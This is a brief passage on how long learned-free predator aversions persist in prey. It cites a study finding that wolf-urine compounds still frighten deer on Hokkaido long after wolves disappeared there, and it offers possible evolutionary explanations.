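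Other aversions appear to last much longer without the predator. *Pyrazine analogues from wolf urine induced unlearned fear in rats* mentions that compounds from wolf urine also frighten deer on the Japanese island of Hokkaido, which has had no wolves since the late nineteenth century. The deer may have kept the aversion because it affected their feeding too little for selection to remove it, or because dogs, close relatives of wolves, kept it somewhat useful.
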